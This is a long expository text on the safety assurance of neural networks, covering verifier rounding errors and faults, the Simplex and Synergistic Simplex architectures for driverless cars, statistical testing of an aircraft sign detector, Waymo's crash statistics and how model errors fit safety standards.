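### Proofs over real numbers and faulty verifiers

Most verification tools model a network's calculations with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't hold the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. A network that satisfies a property in exact arithmetic could therefore violate it on a real chip, and whether it does could depend on the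 order in which the chip adds numbers.

Reluplex itself used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error and restarted from the original equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem when tools disagreed, so they now run every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that under any such rule, the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network. A developer can avoid some of these cases by proving a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.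 At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers can also contain faults. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, either because it was wrong or because the tool did not supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

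Other problem sets cannot expose such mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in the vision-transformer set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could have got the same score. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require machine-checkable proofs, like those for seL4.

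### Robust answers can be wrong

Most properties of image classifiers concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a set distance. The label need not be correct. If a network labels a picture of a pedestrian as a mailbox, a proof of robustness at that picture shows that the network also labels every picture within the set distance as a mailbox.

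Researchers can combine the two requirements in "certified accuracy", the share of test images for which a network's answer is correct and a tool can prove it robust. One network in the 2026 competition, trained specifically to make such proofs easier, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. The other 17.5% of images were classified correctly but not proved robust, because either a small change altered the answer or the tool could not decide within 1,000 seconds.

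Certified accuracy still depends on human labels for the test images, and it covers only images almost identical to them. A photograph of the same street taken a second later will usually differ by far more than 2/255 in many pixels. Some researchers have tried to prove robustness to physical changes such as camera movement. In one of the competition's problem sets, typical movements are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than the vibration of a moving car.

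### No specification for a pedestrian

A pedestrian detector, like a stop-sign detector, has no full written specification. A rule for recognising pedestrians in images would have to work for every posture, type of clothing, distance, background and light level, and for people pushing bicycles. Anyone who could write such a rule could use it as the detector instead of the network.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that if people label the same image differently, no classifier can agree with all of them. They conclude that machine-learning models are unlikely to reach the very high reliability possible for conventional software, because the models lack specifications and the learning process is complex.

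One attempt to avoid the problem uses a second network to describe the images. Researchers trained a generator that produces a picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. They joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, like each ACAS Xu network, and a clear specification that the estimated distance should be close to the requested one. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved this for 8 of 21 cases and refuted it for 12. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover snow if the generator never produces a vehicle in snow. The specification is also wrong if the generator produces a vehicle at the wrong distance.

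### The value of partial properties

A proof can be useful without covering everything a network should do. For example, the proof that an ACAS Xu network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead rules out one dangerous model error for every input in the stated range. If a proof fails, developers can use the counterexample to see where to retrain the network.

Engineers can also specify partial properties for networks without a reference table. The aerospace company Collins contributed three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Nobody can state the correct estimate for every pattern of readings, but engineers can require that an estimate stay within an expected range, or move in the right direction when a reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

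Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees for properties that nobody can specify or prove. These guarantees bound how often a component errs under stated conditions of use. They are weaker than a proof that covers every input, but they can cover what engineers most want to know, such as how often a detector misses a pedestrian.

Neither kind of evidence about a component is enough to show that the whole system is safe. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the network's advice, but whether that advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work.

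### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors can do. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, a complex unverified controller normally operates the machine. If the machine approaches an unsafe state, a simple verified monitor switches control to a simple verified fallback. The architecture is unrelated to the simplex method used in Reluplex.

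This is a form of design diversity, but unlike the versions in a majority vote, the fallback only has to keep the machine safe. It does not have to perform the whole task as well as the complex controller, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify.

The monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. If a car's fallback is to brake to a stop, the monitor has to detect an obstacle before the car is within stopping distance of it. The machine also needs a safe state for the fallback to reach, and a stopped car is safer on an empty street than on a busy freeway.

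### An obstacle detector that can be verified

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driverless cars. It extends Perception Simplex, an earlier design that places a safety layer around a learned driving system. The safety layer uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that groups laser reflections into objects. It tries only to detect that an object is there, without identifying it.

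The geometry of the laser beams determines what this algorithm can detect. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. An obstacle must therefore be taller to be detected further away. This condition also gives the car a maximum safe speed. As an invented example, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.1 metres. The layer can then detect an obstacle half a metre tall at up to 40 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so it can stop within 40 metres from at most 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A delay of half a second before braking lowers the limit to about 17.7 metres per second.

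If the learned system misses an obstacle and the car gets too close, Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop. It treats everything near the car as a potential obstacle in its path, so it also stops for objects in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex tries to reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the two layers exchange information:

- **From the safety layer to the learned system.** The safety layer sends the position of the obstacle and asks for a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe.
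- **From the learned system to the safety layer.** The safety layer receives the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores irrelevant objects.

Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that the layer may use a learned function's output if neither that function nor obstacle detection depends on the other. Lane detection meets this condition in their design. They exclude any function that supplies data to the learned obstacle detector, because an error in that function could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer at the same time.

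They tested the design in simulated daylight without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each result in the table comes from ten runs:

| System | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 1 run, no collisions |
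| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 7 runs, no collisions |

They tested the request for a new plan in a different simulator, because the first learned system could not accept such requests. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has tested both exchanges together in one driving system. There were also too few runs to establish a low collision rate, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

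### Failures outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the learned system's failure to detect an obstacle. It assumes that the sensors and brakes work, the car stays below the safe speed, and the obstacle is tall enough and does not move. Bansal and colleagues note that an obstacle moving away also leaves enough room to stop, so the guarantee can apply to traffic travelling in the same direction on a divided highway. It does not cover vehicles or people crossing the car's path.

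In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when its label for her changed. A detector that does not classify objects would not have had this problem. But the proof would not have applied to her, because she was walking across the road, and a moving person can be outside the car's path at one moment and inside it a second later.

Synergistic Simplex also relies on correct lane detection. If the learned system misses an obstacle and places it in the wrong lane, the safety layer may just release the accelerator when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantees of both Synergistic Simplex and Perception Simplex, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. They accept that Synergistic Simplex is riskier in this case, but describe the increase as marginal.

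Their own formulas allow a larger difference. Suppose that both errors have occurred. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is then f₁ with Perception Simplex and

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

with Synergistic Simplex. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56. These values are invented, and the paper does not estimate the real ones.

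The overall risk also depends on how often the two errors occur together. The paper's definition of independence requires only that neither function use the other's output. They can still share sensor data, and in the simulated car a single end-to-end model produced both outputs. Glare or worn road markings on an unfamiliar street might cause both errors at once, just as hard inputs made separately written programs fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

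The safety layer detects obstacles but does not enforce traffic rules. It would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the lane ahead could be clear. Engineers would need a separate monitor for that rule, and recognising a school bus and its flashing lights in a camera image would again require a learned component.

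## Measuring a model's failure rate: an aircraft sign detector and a robotaxi fleet

When nobody can write a full specification for a neural network, engineers have to estimate how often it makes mistakes. They need a target error rate, a realistic sample of inputs and enough test cases to tell whether the network's rate is acceptable. Pai's study of an aircraft sign detector applies these steps to a modest target. Waymo's crash statistics cover hundreds of millions of miles on the road, but even that is too few to measure how often the rarest accidents happen.

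### A budget for missed signs

Pai's example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for the no-entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If the system recognises a sign, it alerts the crew.

The pilots are responsible for seeing the signs themselves, so the warning is an extra safeguard. The safety assessment therefore rates its failure as "minor", a grade for which aviation guidance allows up to one failure in 1,000 flight hours. The budget for missed signs follows in three steps:

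1. One failure in 1,000 hours corresponds to a probability of 0.004 over an average flight of four hours.
2. The assessment shares this allowance among several causes of failure and gives missed signs 0.0004 per flight.
3. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight, which leaves 0.0002 for each.

Pai states the last figure as a limit of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000. The limit would be much stricter if the crew depended on the system. For example, the allowed rate for a "major" failure condition is 100 times lower.

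### Six detections in twelve images

The system processes 12 images before it determines whether a sign is present, a number that depends on the time available. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), an aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away, so about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for processing the images. By this rough calculation, the network processes about ten images a second.

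A simple program counts the detections and confirms a sign if there are at least six. The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 7 to 12 and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai permits a miss rate of p = 0.1, which gives:

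| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

The total is about 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. A miss rate of 0.124 would use the whole budget, so 0.1 leaves a margin.

Requiring seven detections instead of six would raise the probability of a missed sign to about 0.0005, which is over the budget. Requiring only five would lower it to about 0.000003 but cause more false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until the analysis includes false alarms.

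### When the images fail together

The 12 images of a sign span little more than a second, so they are nearly alike. Glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. With the same miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is about 2,000 times the rate for independent misses and 500 times the budget.

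Suppose the network misses one sign in 5,000 in every image, perhaps because the paint has faded. These signs alone would bring the system to its allowed failure rate, yet they add only 0.0002 to the average miss rate per image, too little for a test on separate images to reveal.

Assuming independence also makes strict targets look easy to meet. If the failure were "major" and the budget 100 times smaller, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. If all images of a sign failed together, the permitted rate would have to fall to 0.000002. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs uses the same mathematics, with programs in place of images.

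Pai accepts that the images are correlated and defends the formula with two arguments. First, random misses lie between the best case, where the network always detects the sign, and the worst case, where it never does. A network that meets the requirements should therefore also meet the budget. Second, the formula only sets requirements, which developers must check with realistic, correlated images.

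The first argument does not exclude the extreme case. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten meets the requirement of 0.1 per image but exceeds the budget by a factor of 500. Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in each sequence to 0.187, which allows two misses in 12. This would prevent whole sequences from failing if every sequence met it. But a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 per image would break this requirement in about 11% of sequences, by missing three or more images.

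The second argument is stronger because the budget is also one of the requirements. A developer who tests the whole system on real sequences does not have to assume anything about how the images in a sequence are related. The developer then has to count signs instead of images. Supporting a rate of 0.0002 with 95% confidence would require the system to recognise the sign in about 15,000 separate encounters without missing one.

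### How many test images

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the measured miss rate is likely to be from the true one. For n independent samples, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most

δ = 2e^(−2nε²).

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The network may miss at most 0.1 of the test images, while the budget tolerates a true miss rate of 0.124. Pai takes half of the difference as the tolerance, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ to 0.001. The calculation is then:

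1. ln(2/0.001) = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.601.
2. 2ε² = 2 × 0.012² = 0.000288.
3. 7.601 / 0.000288 is just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 samples.

Halving the tolerance would quadruple this number. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, which makes it pessimistic, and Pai notes that other methods can justify smaller samples. For a miss rate near 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of about 6,800.

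The choice of statistical method matters more when errors are rare. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs. Using the binomial distribution, the paper calculates that fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images would show with 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this limit. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 18 million images for the same conclusion.

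### Representative samples

All these calculations assume that developers draw independent samples from the conditions of real use. For the airport sign detector, the test images must include different airports, weather, lighting and worn signs in roughly the proportions that aircraft encounter. Pai adds that the operational design domain should cover abnormal inputs too, and that the miss rate stays constant only while the input distribution does.

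Several images of one sign are not independent samples. A developer could collect 26,400 images by taking 12 images of each of 2,200 signs. If the detector either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the test has only 2,200 independent samples, and the tolerance grows from 0.012 to about 0.042. With a measured miss rate of 0.1, the true rate could then be 0.14, which is too high.

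Adding difficult images also changes what a test measures. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) recommend more training on edge cases and near misses when a network's estimated error is too high. They warn that this can break the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping a separate test set with images in realistic proportions.

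A component may also meet conditions that its developers never tested, such as when a car whose detector was tested only on German roads crosses into France. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the component always fails on such inputs. If these make up 0.0005 of all inputs, the stop-sign detector's error rate in tests must be at most 0.0015 for the total to stay within 0.002. Developers cannot get the figure of 0.0005 from test results, so they have to estimate it from records of past use and expert judgement.

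### The limit of failure-free testing

Testing becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low. As with hardware components, the probability of n failure-free hours at a constant failure rate λ is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n failure-free hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 15,000 sign encounters come from the same rule, since 3/0.0002 is 15,000.

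For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the minimum for industrial targets as 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. They report that that many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

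In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Their conclusion covers reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. These models also need too much testing to establish the low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and used Bayesian reasoning to show how little a failure-free test proves by itself. Suppose that an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After n hours without failure, the probability that the system will survive another m hours is

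n / (n + m).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion hours without failure.

### Adding prior evidence

Assessors usually have an opinion before the test, based on proofs, the quality of the development work or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that such evidence helps, but thought that combining it with test results still could not show that a system meets the most extreme targets.

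Later work made more use of the prior probability that a program contains no faults. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combined this probability with evidence of failure-free operation. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a program has no faults, and make the worst possible assumption about its failure rate if it does. After n failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another n hours is then at least 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor with no opinion. The probability of surviving any longer period is at least 90%.

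This argument depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%. It suits a small program with a formal proof much better than a neural network. Kaindl and Kramer expect a learned component always to have some errors, and Pai's requirements allow the sign detector to miss one image in ten. An assessor cannot plausibly assume that such a component never errs, so they need other prior evidence, such as simulations or the record of an earlier version.

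### How many miles for a driverless car?

The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this statistical reasoning to driverless cars, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

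The required distance is much greater if some deaths occur, as one would expect in such a large test. If the cars' death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling their cars, and would need other methods as well.

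Less severe outcomes take less driving to test for because they are more common. For example, to show a rate below 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury, by the rule of three.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. This is just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure, 275 million miles, but Waymo considers it too little to compare deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if nobody dies, and the national death rate may not match the rate on the city streets where Waymo mostly operates.

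Waymo instead compares more common outcomes. It counts every crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. Crashes into a Waymo car that had stopped in the road therefore count. The counts below follow from its published percentages:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
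|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates. They treat the human rate as known and cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference from 58 is far too large to be due to chance.

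Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check on Waymo's analysis of its own fleet. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It included only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Their injury crash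 rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS results varied widely between cities. Carrier Management (2026) lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. If the police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo (2025) reports that police data in California systematically omit crashes with only property damage. But Los Angeles is also in California, so these omissions explain the difference between the two cities only if they are worse in San Francisco.

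### Which human drivers?

The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The human rate of injury crashes varies widely by location. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

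Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbags in this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

The human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA called this safety standard "way too low". Waymo replies to such criticism that it aims to measure how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, a figure needed to calculate their crash rate. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, though human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

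Newer human-driven cars are another stricter standard for comparison, because they have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, although the drivers of the recent models still included both careful and careless people.

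Some of the reduction may come from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

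The results apply only to the places and conditions in the data. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a snowy city, however many miles it includes.

### Every update changes the car

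A crash rate measured over several years combines data from many software releases. Kaindl and Kramer point out that the statistical method in IEC 61508 requires experience with exactly the same software, "without any single change". On that strict reading, miles driven before an update can't be counted as experience with the updated software.

Waymo combines data from its releases because dividing the miles among them would make each result less certain. It notes that researchers also group different manufacturers' products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. The company relies on a separate evaluation before deployment to decide whether a new release is ready.

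The combined results have been fairly stable. Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 82% fewer over 271.3 million. This is evidence that Waymo's development process has repeatedly produced safe releases, but does not guarantee that the next one will be safe. The two figures are not exactly comparable because Waymo changed its method of identifying injury crashes in October 2024 and began adjusting the human rate for where its cars drive.

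The fleet is now large enough to test a single release for some outcomes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts the total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the following quarter. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads. By the rule of three, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The whole fleet could drive that far in less than a month.

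Driving the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths would take about 16 months at the same pace, even if nobody died. Waymo replaced its August 2025 release within three months, so it needs other evidence about fatal crashes. It cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations test the software only on crashes that human drivers had, so they may miss new kinds of crash that the software could cause.

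Crash statistics can also miss a dangerous change in behaviour, such as the one behind the school-bus recall, which led to no known collisions.

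## Is a model's error random, systematic or a third kind?

Pai's requirements for the sign detector set a permitted failure rate for a learned component, as standards do for hardware. However, the network repeats its errors, as a faulty program would. How engineers classify such errors affects what evidence they ask for before deployment and how much they expect redundancy to help.

### Model errors as systematic failures

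*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that methods designed for random hardware failures do not suit AI. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. This works for a valve because engineers know what it should do and have measured how often such valves fail. Software failures come from the design, for example when two parts of a program wrongly change the same variable at the same time. A failure rate does not reveal such a cause, and Khlaaf expects it to be even less informative about a learned model.

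The Tempe crash supports this argument. Testers could have measured precisely how often Uber's classifier mislabeled objects without discovering that the system erased the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure also fits many model errors. The National Academies describe an image classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its developers would have to change the training, perhaps by adding pictures of dogs in snow, because moving the classifier to a new computer would not correct the error.

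The usual remedies for systematic failures are harder to apply to learned models. Standards prescribe strict development methods because the way programmers design and write a program determines what it does. Khlaaf acknowledges that this does not hold for a learned model, whose design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She therefore wants assurance to cover the origin and history of the training data as well as the code.

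Her approach also needs probabilities, even for errors classed as systematic. She grades each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability, but leaves open how to find the probability. In one of her examples, a language model's biased output counts as "occasional", a grade that covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

### Model errors in the budget for random failures

Braband and Schäbe take the opposite approach and treat machine learning as a form of statistics, in which training fits a function to data much as a statistician fits a line to points. Because the fitted function will sometimes be wrong, they propose to deduct its error probability from the allowance for dangerous random failures.

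Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Suppose that the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the system calls anything above 1.96 "right". It then misclassifies 2.5% of left objects. In practice, developers have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a sample, so they also need an allowance for sampling error. If misclassifying a left object is dangerous and the system must meet SIL 1, the budget could be as follows:

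1. The system may fail on at most 0.1 of the occasions when it is needed. Hardware gets 0.05 of this and the learned component gets the other 0.05.
2. Of the learned component's share, 0.025 covers misclassification, calculated with pessimistic values for the mean and standard deviation.
3. The remaining 0.025 covers the possibility that the true values are even worse, with 0.0125 for each.

At SIL 4, the whole budget would be at most 0.0001. The calculation also assumes that the measurements are normally distributed, and no comparably simple assumption describes camera images.

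Braband and Schäbe illustrate the danger of a wrong assumption with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have almost the same usual summary statistics and best-fitting straight line, but a plot shows that the line suits only one. In another, the points follow a curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. Braband and Schäbe call such mistakes "systematic flaws in the model", so their statistical approach does not eliminate systematic failures.

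As a test problem, they ask other researchers to justify a classifier of points in a plane under a recognised safety standard, without knowing how the points arose. They conclude that if nobody can do this under assumptions that are reasonable to check, at least some types of learning algorithm are unusable for safety functions.

Kläs and colleagues also set a numerical target, although they accept that the model's faults are systematic. Systematic faults contribute to how often a safety function fails, so a total that leaves them out is too low. Pai includes missed signs, labelled "insufficient performance", in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a system failure from the probabilities of its causes. Pai acknowledges that fault trees conventionally include only hardware failures.

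Adding the probabilities is legitimate whether or not the errors are random. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B),

even if they have a common cause. Multiplying their probabilities to find how often both occur requires independence.

Suppose a designer duplicates the SIL 1 system, so that it fails only if both copies fail. Each copy fails with probability 0.1, so if their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01, on the border of SIL 2. But if both copies contain the same network and receive the same input, they make every model error together, with probability 0.05. Independent hardware failures in both copies add at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The true total is about 0.052, well short of SIL 2. Engineers can therefore count model errors toward the same failure limit as random failures, but must not treat them as random when calculating the benefit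 of redundancy.

### Insufficient performance with nothing broken

Standards for cars offer a third category. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes hazards from a function that is not good enough for the situation even though nothing in it has broken. The ISO/IEC technical report of 2024 calls this "performance limitation". The specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), uses the same idea.

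The category suits a component whose developers expect it to be wrong sometimes. Pai's sign detector can miss one image in ten and still meet its requirement, so a single miss is not evidence of a defect. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error that can remain after careful training:

- **Approximation.** The type of model cannot represent the correct function exactly. For example, no straight line can follow a curve, however much data the developers collect.
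- **Estimation.** The training examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the one that works best in use.
- **Optimisation.** The training procedure may stop before it finds the function that fits the examples best.

Sensors also limit a model's accuracy, since a camera cannot capture what is behind another vehicle. More training data can reduce estimation error but cannot supply information missing from the image.

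This is probably not a third kind of failure. Developers choose the type of model, the examples and the training procedure, so errors from these sources are caused by the design, as systematic failures are. Ordinary programs have performance limits too. The lidar algorithm in Synergistic Simplex contains no learned part, but it can miss an obstacle that is too low to detect at its distance. "Insufficient performance" describes how well a component suits its task, while "random" and "systematic" describe where a failure comes from, so one event can fit both descriptions.

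The category is still useful because it prompts developers to look for situations in which an intact system behaves badly, which an analysis that starts from broken parts can miss. But the category could also make a design mistake, such as Uber's rule for erasing earlier positions, look like an unavoidable limit.

### Understanding how a component works

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) focus less on the kind of error than on whether engineers understand the component. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers also need good reasons to believe that a component has few or no faults, and those reasons come from knowing how it works.

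With such reasons, a modest amount of testing can support a much longer period of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, the assessor can expect about another 10n hours without one. If a small fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that year. Experience from that year then supports a larger fleet in the next. They call this procedure bootstrapping. They accept that the earliest users face a higher estimated risk, but consider it low enough for the hours flown or driven in that period.

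A developer of a neural network cannot justify the initial 95%, because nobody can explain how the network works in enough detail to rule out dangerous errors. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far from sufficient for assurance. They would place most of the trust in other parts of the system, such as simple verified monitors.

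Their argument does not rule out using measured failure rates when the target is modest. They associate a rate of 10⁻³ with weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ with modest assurance and 10⁻⁹ with strong assurance. Pai's limit of one missed sign in 5,000 falls between the weak and modest levels, and a developer could test it directly.

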